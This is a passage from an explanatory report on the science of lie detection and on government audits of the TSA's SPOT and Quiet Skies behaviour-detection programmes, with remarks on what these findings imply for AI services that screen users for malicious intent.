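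Judges may score 54% because they rely on false stereotypes about liars, because good cues hardly exist, or both. Teaching judges the right cues should help with the first problem but won't help with the second. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set out to measure how much each problem contributes.

In 51 of the 58 countries covered by one survey, looking away was the sign of lying that people named most often. But the signs people name are a poor guide to how they judge. Hartwig and Bond examined how strongly various cues correlated with judges' verdicts, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Looking away had a correlation of only 0.28 with a verdict of "lie". The correlations were stronger for seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and judges tended to believe plausible stories (−0.47). These impressions are closer to the signs liars actually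 give than looking away is.

To separate the two explanations, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, a method from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception. It treats the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the truth, and it breaks the judge's accuracy into three parts:

1. Find the combination of cues that best predicts who is lying. Its predictions correlated 0.36 with the truth.
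2. Find the combination of the same cues that best predicts the judges' verdicts. Its predictions correlated 0.63 with the verdicts.
3. Compare the two sets of predictions. They correlated 0.93 with each other, so judges weighed the cues in nearly the right way.

If the errors in the first two predictions are unrelated, the judges' accuracy is the product of the three numbers:

0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

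The main limit on judges' accuracy is how weakly the cues predict lying. Judges who weighed the cues perfectly and consistently would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.36. Lens model studies of other human judgments have found an average accuracy of 0.56, mainly because the cues in those studies predicted the truth far better, with a correlation of 0.80.

The figure of 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. If the errors are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. However, there is more direct evidence that judges mostly use sensible cues. In 25 groups of speakers, researchers had measured both which cues went with lying and which went with being disbelieved, and these were largely the same ones (a correlation of 0.72). Judges'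 main mistake was to treat weak cues as strong ones. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with their verdicts but only 0.09 with lying.

A classifier trained on human labels could inherit this mistake, because people's suspicions follow visible cues more closely than lies do.

Some psychologists think that people sense more about whether someone is lying than their verdicts show, and that deliberate reasoning gets in the way. Hartwig and Bond cite a study in which people in close relationships gave inaccurate explicit verdicts but reported feeling more suspicious when they watched a lie. In other experiments, judges felt more confident after a true statement than after a false one, whether they judged it true or false. Hartwig and Bond consider the idea worth testing, for example by distracting judges so that they have to rely on intuition. But they don't expect a large improvement,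 since intuition depends on the same weak cues.

### Professionals, natural talent and training

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and lay people judged the same statements. The professionals included police officers, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. On average, the lay people were very slightly more accurate (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). The interval rules out any sizeable average advantage for professionals at this task.

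Experience may not help much because it brings little feedback. An officer who waves a liar through will probably never find out, and one who stops an honest traveller may go on believing that the traveller was hiding something.

A few people may still have a rare gift for detecting lies, and a programme could try to recruit them, but one high score would not be enough to identify them because some people will score well by luck. If 41 people each judged 16 statements by tossing a coin, we would expect one or two of them to get at least 12 right (75%). A programme would need to test whether the same people do well again. Hartwig and Bond report that a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that individuals barely differed in their ability to detect lies.

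Training has a better record, although the gains are modest. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 controlled studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Only 11 studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, and in those it improved by 0.42 on lies but only 0.06 on truths. The trained judges seem to have become better at telling lies from truths, since suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognising truths. This kind of improvement is less useful for screening, though, because training did almost nothing to reduce false flags.

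The content of the training also matters. Hauch and colleagues found larger gains from teaching people to attend to what a speaker says. Training in body language or tone of voice had only small effects, as did telling judges whether they had been right. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a popular method that teaches people to spot very brief facial expressions. They randomly assigned 90 people to this training, to bogus training or to none, and those trained in micro-expressions did no better than the others.

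Tests of lie-detection training need an important safeguard, a comparison group trained in bogus cues. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which training in real cues slightly improved judges' performance, but so did training in cues unrelated to lying. The course may have just made people try harder. An agency that tests its officers before and after a course, without a comparison group, could easily credit such an effect to the course content.

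### Lies in writing

An AI service usually sees only text, but lacking the speaker's face and voice is a smaller handicap than it sounds. Bond and DePaulo report that in ten comparisons, people who read a transcript were better at telling lies from truths than people who watched a silent video. The transcript readers did about as well as people who could hear the speaker.

The most useful verbal cues are more typical of honest accounts than of lies. People recalling a real event tend to mention more of what they saw and heard, and to place it at a particular time and in particular surroundings. In *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) name the total number of details as the best of the often-studied verbal cues, with an effect size of 0.55. That is nearly twice the 0.30 in the 2003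 analysis. With an effect of this size, picking the less detailed account from a random pair of one liar and one truth-teller would identify the liar about 65% of the time.

Vrij and colleagues add that practitioners often tell them they can't use a count of details to detect lies. The count means little unless the listener knows how many details an honest person would give, which depends on the event, the question and how talkative the speaker is. A researcher running an experiment can compare dozens of people describing the same event, but an investigator may have only one person's account.

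Chatbot users often make requests, such as asking how to open a lock without a key, and a request can't be true or false. A user may claim to be a locksmith, but a one-sentence claim contains few details to count. An honest locksmith has no reason to write more, and a burglar can ask another chatbot to write a detailed, plausible account. Verbal cues seem better suited to long statements about past events, such as insurance claims or witness interviews.

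Using a machine as the judge does not remove the difficulty. Markowitz and Levine (2025) found in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* that an older Google model reached 57.7% accuracy at best.

### Do higher stakes give liars away?

Lying about an opinion to please an experimenter is very different from lying to the police. Ekman and others argue that when a lie matters, the liar feels guilt or a fear of getting caught, and that these emotions show in the face and voice. On this view, the 54% comes from studying trivial lies. Some of the evidence supports this. In 20 studies that deliberately varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect (d = 0.17). *Cues to deception* also reports clearer cues in motivated liars, especially when their self-image was at stake rather than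 just money.

But comparisons across the whole literature found no such advantage. Motivated speakers looked less honest even when they were telling the truth. In silent videos, judges believed 54% of the statements by unmotivated speakers but only 47% of those by motivated ones. A nervous traveller who badly wants to catch a flight may look more like a liar for the same reason.

In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested the leakage theory without human judges. They gathered data on 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had used several cues at once to predict who was lying. In 16 of these groups the speakers were highly motivated, mostly because they were real suspects trying to cover up a crime. The correlation between the predictions and the truth was 0.55 for highly motivated speakers and 0.54 for speakers with no special motivation. Strong emotion also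 made no significant difference, and neither did whether the speakers were students.

A possible explanation is that innocent suspects are also desperate to be believed, so high stakes frighten both the innocent and the guilty, and this fear hides any difference between them. The psychologist Aldert Vrij has made a similar argument about the effects of context.

Sixteen groups are not many, and the absence of a significant difference does not prove that high-stakes lies are equally detectable. The psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke have suggested that such lies produce different cues, not just more of them, and Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that their analysis can't settle this. Ten Brinke and colleagues still expect more leakage when the consequences are serious. Levine complains that supporters of this theory often reason in a circle. If an experiment finds no cues, they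 say the stakes must have been too low, and they cite the absence of cues as evidence. To avoid this, they would need to say beforehand how high the stakes have to be.

In their 2014 analysis, Hartwig and Bond also produced the best figure for behavioural cues. They estimated that an equation combining several cues would classify about 68% of new statements correctly, compared with 54% for human judges. If the equation were equally accurate on lies and truths, its likelihood ratio would still be only about 2.1. With one liar per 1,000 people, about 2 in 1,000 of those it flagged would be lying.

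The 68% figure was estimated by statistically correcting the original results, not by testing the equations on new lies. To build such an equation, researchers also need many statements from similar situations and must already know which are false. Airports and AI services have few confirmed attack planners to learn from. The number of cues in an equation had no significant relation to its accuracy, and the best single cue accounted for much of that accuracy, so a long checklist of indicators is not necessarily better than a short one.

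### When lies are rare

Outside the laboratory, people seldom face equal numbers of lies and truths. Levine calls the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect, and points out that it makes overall accuracy depend on the proportion of statements that are lies. If judges recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their accuracy is about 60% when 95% of statements are true and about 48% when 95% are lies.

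Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. This works well because most people are honest most of the time. Laboratory studies interrupt this habit by asking judges to decide whether each statement is true, when half are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, focusing on the judges' bias towards belief and the effect of the usual 50–50 split.

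The objection is a fair one about error rates. An airport officer who accused 39% of honest passengers would soon have to stop, so a real officer must be much less suspicious than a laboratory judge. But a less suspicious judge also catches fewer liars. Bond and DePaulo calculated that honest and dishonest statements differed in apparent honesty by only 0.24 standard deviations on average. On the standard bell-curve assumptions, a judge with that ability who accused just 1% of honest speakers would catch fewer than 2% of liars. Different base rates would therefore change the score of 54% without making the judges any better at telling lies from truth.

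Levine advises paying less attention to demeanour and more to the content of what people say, its context and ways of persuading people to tell the truth. This fits how people catch liars in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo report that people asked how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. The discovery often took days, weeks or months, and came from physical evidence or from somebody else. Most experiments exclude this kind of information, so they show how little a judge can learn from a brief look at a stranger. They don't show that lies are undetectable to an investigator who can check the facts.

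### Asking better questions

If good cues are scarce, an interviewer can try to create some. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which volunteers handled a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the volunteers' fingerprints were on the briefcase, both the thieves and the innocent gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something. Observers couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, many thieves denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

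Other methods make lying more difficult. In one experiment, interviewers asked people to tell their story backwards, which made the differences between liars and truth-tellers clearer and observers more accurate. Another approach uses memory aids from police interviewing, which help an honest witness recall more details but give a liar more to invent. Unanticipated questions are meant to push liars beyond the story they have prepared. For example, an interviewer might ask someone who claims to have eaten at a restaurant to sketch the layout. Bond and DePaulo provide some independent support for this reasoning, having found that judges were slightly better at detecting unprepared lies than prepared ones (d = 0.14).

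These methods are more promising than watching faces, and researchers have also tried structured questioning at airports. These methods would be hard for an AI service to copy. The briefcase experiment worked because the suspects didn't know what the interviewer already knew. A service may have useful records of earlier conversations, but the user also knows what was said and can avoid contradicting it. An unexpected question is also much less useful when the user can spend an hour on the answer, or leave. The service could still ask what a request is for when the answer would change its response, as long as it doesn't treat a smooth answer as proof of innocence.

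### Lying and meaning harm

The experiments mostly concern lies about past events or present feelings, whereas a screener wants to know what someone plans to do. A past event can leave evidence, such as fingerprints, but a plan may leave none. People can also change their minds, so a false account of someone's intentions may later come true, and an honest one may turn out to be wrong. An experimenter can tell volunteers to lie about their plans but can't control what they would have gone on to do.

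Many people lie to screeners for reasons that have nothing to do with violence. A passenger may be hiding an affair or undeclared cigarettes, and a chatbot user may pretend to be a nurse to get a direct answer about their own medication. Suppose that 80% of people planning an attack lie to the screener and 20% of everyone else does. These figures are invented and probably favour the screener. Even a perfect lie detector would then flag attackers only four times as often as other people, a likelihood ratio of 4. If one person in 100,000 were planning an attack, only about 4 in every 100,000 people flagged would be attackers. For a typical laboratory judge, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1.

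Malicious users may not need to lie either. A user who plans to poison someone can ask a factual question about a poison without giving a reason, so there is no lie to detect. Others are frank about what they want, like the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. If his lawyer was right that he owned no guns, the false part of his account made him look more dangerous than he was.

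## Government audits of airport behaviour detection

TSA's airport programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), began in 2003 at Logan airport in Boston. Staff there based its half-day training course on an existing one for the Massachusetts State Police. According to GAO, agencies such as the FBI and the Secret Service treated reading behaviour as one skill among many, while SPOT officers did little else and used a points system for it. Annual spending rose from $21 million in fiscal year 2007 to about $200 million by 2010.

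### How officers scored a passenger

SPOT officers memorised 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, and the points assigned to each. Their basic training took seven days, four in a classroom and three on the job. They added up the points in their heads as they watched the queue. When something caught their attention, a short conversation with the passenger usually resolved their concern.

Both officers in a pair had to agree that a passenger's score had passed the threshold before sending the passenger to be searched. They did not have to agree on which signs they had seen, so they could pick the same person for different reasons. During the search and conversation, they kept adding points to the score, and they called the police if the total passed a higher threshold. The police then decided whether to check for outstanding warrants, which SPOT officers could not do themselves.

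TSA officials told GAO that they had used professional judgment to develop the points system, which they hoped would make the process more objective. A total score gives officers a definite rule to follow, but the rule's accuracy depends on how well each sign indicates a threat, which TSA had not tested. Paul Ekman, whose research on emotions TSA cited in support of several indicators, reviewed the scoring system and watched officers at work. He told GAO it was unclear whether the system could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research to validate it.

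Ekman also wanted to know how long officers could watch a crowd before they tired. TSA later assumed in its planning that an officer could properly assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. GAO found that TSA had no data on how many passengers its officers actually assessed, or on how fatigue affected them.

### The 2010 audit

In May 2010, GAO reported that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before finding out whether it could identify dangerous passengers. TSA had run trials at several New England airports, mainly to see whether airports could operate the programme. Officials called the trials a success because the airports had fitted SPOT into their routines. They also cited results such as finding two people with illegal drugs in Providence, but didn't compare these with what officers would have found by searching people at random.

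TSA replied that it had needed to respond quickly to threats that other checks might miss, and that nobody had rigorously validated any comparable programme. It also cited unpublished government studies. The National Research Council had found no scientific consensus in 2008 that any behavioural surveillance technique was ready for use against terrorism. Council officials told GAO that agencies should be cautious about relying on research that had not been peer-reviewed.

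TSA increased the number of officers almost fifteenfold between March 2007 and July 2009 without a comparison group. Urgency is a fair reason to start a programme before the evidence is in, but it doesn't explain the missing comparison group. Searching some passengers at random from the beginning would have provided one, and would have cost little relative to the expansion.

GAO also traced the travel of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, at least 23 times in total. One flew out of Minneapolis in December 2007 to join terrorists in Somalia. Another left Newark in August 2008 for terrorist training in Pakistan, as part of a plan to attack the New York subway.

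These cases are embarrassing for the programme but weak evidence against it. GAO did not establish whether SPOT officers were watching those queues or noticed anything about the travellers. The two men in its examples were travelling to join or train with terrorists, not to attack the plane, so they may have had little reason to fear a search.

The number of cases is also too small to show much. Even if officers missed the travellers on all 23 occasions, SPOT might still detect 12% of such people, since a programme with that detection rate would have about a 5% chance of missing all 23 times. A 12% detection rate would be more than 1,500 times better than chance, because officers referred only about one boarding passenger in 13,000 for a search, and random searches at that rate would detect about 0.008% of terrorists.

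GAO recommended that TSA look into studying checkpoint video of people later charged with terrorism offences, to find out whether they had shown any of the signs. TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), agreed that this could be useful.

### What happened to the people referred

The table combines figures from GAO's 2010 and 2013 audits. The earlier figures cover all SPOT airports, while the later ones cover 49 of the airports that TSA considered most at risk of attack.

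| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for a search and conversation | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Referred to the police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests per 1,000 people searched | 7.1 | 6.0 |

Of the 1,083 people arrested in the earlier period, 427 were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 had forged documents and 125 had suspected drugs. The rest included people arrested for drunkenness, theft and domestic violence. SPOT officials told GAO they did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist or of anyone planning terrorism.

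The database listed similar reasons for the 365 later arrests: forged documents, illegal presence in the country, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". GAO did not publish the number in each category, because TSA had found problems with the arrest records when it checked the database.

TSA officials also said that TSA had referred 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to investigate possible links to terrorism, but they couldn't document that number. They gave reports on three cases to GAO, in which passengers were carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. The police had questioned these passengers and let them fly. TSA rarely if ever heard how other agencies' investigations ended, so it had little chance to learn from its mistakes.

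To tell whether SPOT's indicators helped, TSA needed to know how many arrests would have followed from searching people at random. Officers who search and question 61,000 people for any reason will find some drugs and forged papers, so the 365 arrests don't show that the programme worked. SPOT could still have been useful although more than 99% of the people searched were never arrested, because even an excellent screen for a rare threat produces mostly false flags.

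### The 2011 validation study

DHS paid a contractor to compare SPOT with random selection. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers selected using SPOT and 71,589 who were supposed to be selected at random. The contractor classed passengers as high-risk if they had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if they were arrested. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which outcome it counted. A DHS official told Congress that the figure was nine.

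These figures estimate lift, which can be high even when nearly every flag is wrong. GAO obtained the data, repeated some of the analysis and concluded that the study had not reliably measured even the lift.

#### What the study counted as success

None of the outcomes was an attack or a plan for one, so the JASON advisers' 2008 objection to treating smugglers as stand-ins for terrorists also applied here. According to GAO, the advisers also pointed out that people tended to explain suspicious behaviour after the fact. Officers who learn that a nervous passenger is guilty of something can easily conclude that guilt caused the nervousness, when the passenger might just hate flying.

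A proxy outcome can still be useful if there is good reason to think it correlates with the real one. Someone with cocaine in their luggage has reason to fear a search, and so does someone with a bomb. But an attacker who has accepted death may feel differently from a smuggler who fears prison, and a terrorist on a reconnaissance trip may have nothing to hide in their luggage. TSA's November 2012 performance plan included a measure of how closely the proxy outcomes were related to terrorism or malicious intent. TSA gave its existing data on this measure a score of zero.

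#### Unequal exposure to the police

SPOT's results were best when the study counted arrests, but the scoring system favoured SPOT on this measure. Officers called the police when a passenger's points reached a set total, which was the same for passengers selected by SPOT and those selected at random. Passengers selected by SPOT had already reached the first threshold when the search began, while randomly selected passengers usually had few points or none. Police were therefore much more likely to meet passengers selected by SPOT, and they could arrest only the passengers they met.

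The real thresholds are secret, but suppose that a search required 6 points and a call to the police required 10. If SPOT officers sent a passenger to be searched with 6 points, and he showed signs of nervousness worth 4 more during the search, they would call the police. A randomly selected passenger who behaved the same way during the search would have only 4 points and would go on to the gate.

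This could create a large apparent advantage even if the indicators were worthless. For example, one passenger in 200 in each group might have an outstanding warrant. If officers referred 14% of the SPOT group to the police but only 1% of the random group, and the police checked everyone referred, they would arrest about 16 of the 23,265 SPOT passengers and about 4 of the 71,589 random ones. SPOT would seem 14 times better at finding wanted people, although both groups contained the same proportion of them.

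This kind of error, called verification bias, arises when investigators check flagged cases more thoroughly than unflagged ones. An AI company would make the same mistake if it read the full history of only the flagged accounts and then announced that they contained far more violations than others.

The reasons for the arrests suggest that something similar happened at the airports. GAO found that every arrested passenger in the random group had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, which officers could discover in a search. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither. Police arrested them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry. GAO suggested that the study could have treated the groups equally by calling the police only when a search turned up a serious prohibited or illegal item. According to GAO, the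 study found that SPOT was only "slightly more likely" than random selection to find such items and forged documents.

#### Officers who knew how each passenger was chosen

The officers searching the passengers knew which ones SPOT had selected. They may have expected the others to be harmless and searched them less carefully. The contractor trained officers to treat everyone the same but admitted that it could not fully control what they did. One outside expert suggested that some officers should have selected the passengers and others searched them without knowing which group each passenger was in.

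#### Uneven sampling

The contractor had proposed sampling from 143 airports to represent the whole programme. TSA instead used 43 airports whose local officials had decided to take part, and let managers there choose the checkpoints and times for random selection. We therefore can't infer from the results how SPOT performed at the other airports.

The study started at 24 airports and added most of the rest in July 2010, after TSA realised it was not collecting enough random cases. Officers randomly selected about 2,500 passengers in June and more than 20,000 in August. As a result, 61% of the random cases came from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT cases. If summer holidaymakers are less likely than other travellers to carry forged papers, part of SPOT's apparent advantage came from this difference in timing. The bias could also run the other way, since nobody measured how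 the share of high-risk passengers changed over the year.

#### Departures from random selection

Officers were supposed to select the first passenger to cross a marked point at a set time. At one airport, they instead called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Officials at several airports also excluded certain kinds of passenger because they thought it unreasonable to search them.

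The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check on the procedure, and it didn't reach nine of those until the last two months of the study, when it was too late to correct most of the data.

According to GAO, the excluded passengers were potentially lower-risk. Leaving them out would have made the random group riskier than the travelling public, which would have made SPOT look worse than it was. The unequal exposure to the police made SPOT look better than it was, and the effect of the seasonal imbalance is unknown. Nobody can correct for all this afterwards, so SPOT's real lift could have been well above 1 or close to it.

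DHS had asked 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals to review the study's methods. They met for a day to evaluate its results, but TSA did not let them see the data, the individual indicators or the full final report. Several complained that this made their job harder.

### Did the indicators mean anything?

The contractor also analysed 247,630 SPOT referrals from 2006 to 2010 to find out which of the indicators officers had learned to look for were associated with forged documents, illegal items or arrests. It reported that 14 of 41 were. GAO analysed the full set of referrals and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were significantly more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk.

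GAO did not consider the data reliable enough to settle the matter either way. For example, the database allowed officers to record only eight behaviours per passenger, even if they had seen more.

These results may also mislead because everyone in the database had already scored enough points for a search. Suppose that sweating is unrelated to forged papers, while avoiding the document checker is a sign of them. Many passengers who reached the threshold by sweating would not have avoided the checker, so among the people searched, sweating would look like a sign of innocence. To find out what an indicator means among everyone in the queue, researchers would also have to record it for passengers who were not flagged.

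### Did officers apply the indicators consistently?

GAO compared the referral rates of 2,199 officers at 49 airports. On average, they referred 1.6 passengers for a search per 160 hours of SPOT duty, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. Referrals to the police ranged from 0 to 8. At least 76 officers were not connected with any referral in two years.

Luck is unlikely to explain such a wide range. An officer who worked 2,000 hours at the average rate would make about 20 referrals, and the chance of making none would be negligible. But some officers may have worked only briefly, and officers at different airports see different passengers. GAO found that the airport accounted for far more of the variation than officers' age, experience, education and other characteristics, which together explained only 3%. Differences in passenger numbers did not fully explain the gap between airports.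 TSA suggested other causes, such as the mix of passengers and how readily the local police responded, but could not supply data to test them.

Different referral rates therefore don't prove that officers interpreted the same behaviour differently. Identical rates wouldn't have proved agreement either, because two officers could each refer two passengers a month and never choose the same one. To test inter-rater reliability directly, TSA could show many officers the same video and compare their scores. It had not done this by the 2013 audit, although it planned a study for 2014. Its inspection teams checked whether officers followed procedures, including the rules on paperwork and clothing, but generally not whether they interpreted the indicators consistently.

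The contractor was worried about how well TSA had defined the indicators and proposed working with officers to improve the definitions before the main validation study began. TSA went ahead with the study without doing this.

### The 2017 audit

By 2017, TSA had cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and had hired a contractor to look for supporting research. TSA gave GAO 178 sources, and GAO judged only three of them to be valid evidence, meaning original research that met generally accepted research standards and supported the specific indicator for which TSA had cited it.

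| What GAO found | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
| Reviews and other publications without original data | 21 |
| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound research that did not support the indicator cited | 12 |
| Valid evidence | 3 |
| Total | 178 |

The three valid sources supported eight of the 36 indicators, and seven of those eight had just one source each. TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28. The revised list included how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are.

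GAO required each source to support the specific indicator, which excluded most of the sound research. A good study may show that frightened people behave differently in general, but an officer can't use it to interpret one passenger's swallowing. AI companies could apply the same test to each phrase or pattern of requests they treat as suspicious.

Even the eight supported indicators had met only a modest standard of evidence. One relevant study is enough to justify further research on an indicator, but it doesn't show how many innocent passengers would display the same sign in a real queue.

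In September 2017, GAO compared what TSA knew about the effectiveness of six of its security measures. TSA had data on passenger prescreening, checkpoint screening, baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs, but none on behaviour detection or air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. TSA had also not measured whether any of the six deterred attackers. GAO accepted that deterrence is hard to measure but noted that methods existed.

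### What Homeland Security said in reply

In 2013, DHS rejected GAO's recommendation that TSA limit funding for behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence that the indicators worked. DHS accused GAO of introducing errors by using different statistical methods from the contractor's. GAO answered that it had first repeated the contractor's analysis with the same methods. The contractor had split the data in half, partly to guard against chance findings. GAO then also analysed the full set, because splitting it made real associations harder to detect.

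DHS also argued that the laboratory studies of trivial lies GAO had relied on have little bearing on someone on a suicide mission, and that GAO had overlooked research DHS could not publish for security reasons. GAO replied that it had reviewed the studies DHS gave it, including a classified literature review, and that the published research covered some high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. None of these experiments involved real terrorists at an airport, which is a reason to run better tests but does not justify assuming that the indicators work.

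DHS also objected that SPOT officers looked for simple emotions, such as fear and stress, rather than for lies or terrorists, and sent people who showed those emotions for a closer look. It cited the National Research Council's 2008 report, which found that behaviour and bodily signs reveal simple emotions fairly well. If DHS described the officers' task correctly, the finding that people identify lies only 54% of the time is less relevant than GAO suggested.

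The same report found weak scientific support for detecting deception and none for detecting terrorist intent. So even if officers could recognise fear reliably, they would still need evidence that frightened passengers were more dangerous than calm ones. GAO also pointed out that TSA's own strategic plan required behaviour detection to be dedicated to finding people who intended harm.

DHS also complained that GAO had ignored what passengers say, although talking to them was a large part of the officers' work. GAO replied that officers talked to passengers after selecting them and that passengers didn't have to answer. This isn't entirely convincing, because GAO itself described SPOT officers talking briefly to people in the queue. But these brief exchanges are very different from the structured questioning that has shown promise in experiments.

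In 2011, TSA began a trial of something closer to that, in which specially trained officers interviewed every passenger at a checkpoint. The officers had trouble keeping the new indicators apart from those used in SPOT. In its report on the trial, TSA also warned that many of the new indicators were ambiguous enough to allow misuse or profiling, and it did not expand the trial.

DHS warned that cutting behaviour detection could weaken the other layers of security. GAO replied that TSA had never compared it with its other screening methods, so nobody knew what it contributed.

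In 2017, DHS said TSA could not ignore some common-sense indicators "with or without valid evidence", according to Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program*. DHS gave the example of a person with unusual exposed wires or electrical switches. Screeners don't need a controlled trial to justify investigating wires, because they are a possible sign of a bomb, whereas a hard swallow is at best a possible sign of an emotion. Techdirt adds that an ordinary screener might well spot the wires without special training.

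### Not shown to work, or shown not to work?

GAO's main conclusion was that TSA had not shown that SPOT worked, which leaves open whether it did. The 2011 study was too flawed to show either that SPOT beat random selection or that the two were equally good. Similarly, an indicator with no valid study behind it may be useless, or it may work but never have been properly tested.

The lack of any known terrorist arrest is also weak evidence that SPOT failed. Few if any passengers at these checkpoints were about to attack a plane, so even a perfect programme might have caught nobody. To show that SPOT failed, researchers would have needed to know how many people with something to hide passed through the checkpoints and how many of them the officers caught. In its 2012 plan, TSA proposed sending actors through to measure this, but it had not yet collected such data.

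The evidence against some claims made for the programme is stronger. The laboratory research makes it very unlikely that officers could reliably recognise deception from a brief look at a stranger. GAO also showed that a lift of up to 52 was not a credible estimate. It is still entirely possible that officers have a modest ability to pick out nervous smugglers.

The distinction matters less for funding decisions. TSA was spending about $200 million a year and searching tens of thousands of innocent people, so it was reasonable to expect it to prove that the programme worked. Otherwise, an agency could keep any programme going indefinitely by never testing it well enough to reveal a failure.

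In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted a report with evidence for its indicators. TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers and $196 million into ordinary passenger screening. According to GAO, TSA officials said the audit's recommendation was one of several factors in the decision to reduce the number of officers, along with the need for more screeners as passenger numbers grew.

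### Profiling

When indicators are vague, officers can use them to justify choosing someone for other reasons. GAO asked 25 randomly selected officers whether colleagues at their airport referred passengers because of race, national origin or appearance instead of behaviour. Twenty had not seen this, but five said it was happening, including at least one at each of the four airports GAO visited. Another seven officers contacted GAO on their own initiative to report profiling. GAO did not verify these claims.

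TSA's investigators concluded in 2010 that a manager at Newark had directed some profiling, and TSA fired the manager. They found no evidence of a quota for referrals, but many Newark officers believed that making more referrals led to promotion. At Boston, the DHS inspector general found no sign that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

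TSA could not check for a wider pattern of profiling because its referral database had no field for race. GAO tried to match referrals with a law enforcement database, but that database recorded race inconsistently and had no identifier in common with TSA's. A small study of a similar programme abroad had already suggested that profiling could explain why behavioural selection seemed to work better than random selection.

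GAO audited behaviour detection again in 2019, when TSA still used it to some extent. It found that TSA had policies and training against unlawful profiling, but that the checklists supervisors used to oversee behaviour detection did not include a check for profiling. Passengers filed about 3,700 civil rights complaints between October 2015 and February 2018, but these covered all TSA screening, so they can't show how often behaviour detection was to blame. GAO recommended a specific check for profiling, and DHS agreed.

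### Quiet Skies

Another TSA programme, Quiet Skies, began with travel records instead of behaviour. It applied rules based on intelligence and travel patterns to passengers' data to pick out people who were not on a terrorist watch list. They received extra screening at the airport, and air marshals followed some onto flights. The *Boston Globe* revealed the programme in July 2018 and reported that the marshals noted whether these travellers fidgeted, sweated or stared. According to the newspaper, TSA officials told congressional staff that marshals had watched about 5,000 US citizens over several months and found none of them suspicious.

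In 2020, the DHS inspector general found that TSA had not planned or managed Quiet Skies properly. TSA had not always followed its own guidance, and it had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether the programme was effective. The lack of such measures was also one of the main mistakes of SPOT, and GAO had first pointed it out several years earlier.

Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, ended Quiet Skies in June 2025. She said it cost about $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack, and that the Biden administration had used it to target opponents and favour allies. As an example of favouritism, the department said TSA had exempted the husband of Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, after the senator contacted the agency. Shaheen's office replied that she had asked about a series of invasive airport searches of her husband, and had not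 known that TSA had put him on a Quiet Skies list or taken him off it.

The claim of political abuse remains in dispute. Attackers are so rare that the lack of a foiled attack is weak evidence against Quiet Skies, as it was against SPOT. A better reason for doubt was the inspector general's finding five years earlier that TSA had no way of knowing whether the programme worked.

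## Field trials with planted targets and studies of rare targets

GAO could not tell how many smugglers or wanted people SPOT officers had missed. Researchers can measure misses by recruiting people to lie, mixing them in with real passengers, and counting how many get through.

Planting targets among real passengers measures sensitivity directly. It is less useful for measuring the false positive rate, because some of the real passengers are lying too, so an agent who stops a real passenger hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

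### Planted liars at European airports

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) describes a trial of this kind that compared two ways of interviewing airline passengers on flights to the United States with two large American carriers. US rules require these carriers to have every passenger interviewed before leaving a foreign airport (Dando and Ormerod, 2020, *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening*). In the standard interview, agents ask everyone the same questions and look for "suspicious signs" such as sweating, agitation or unsuitable clothes.

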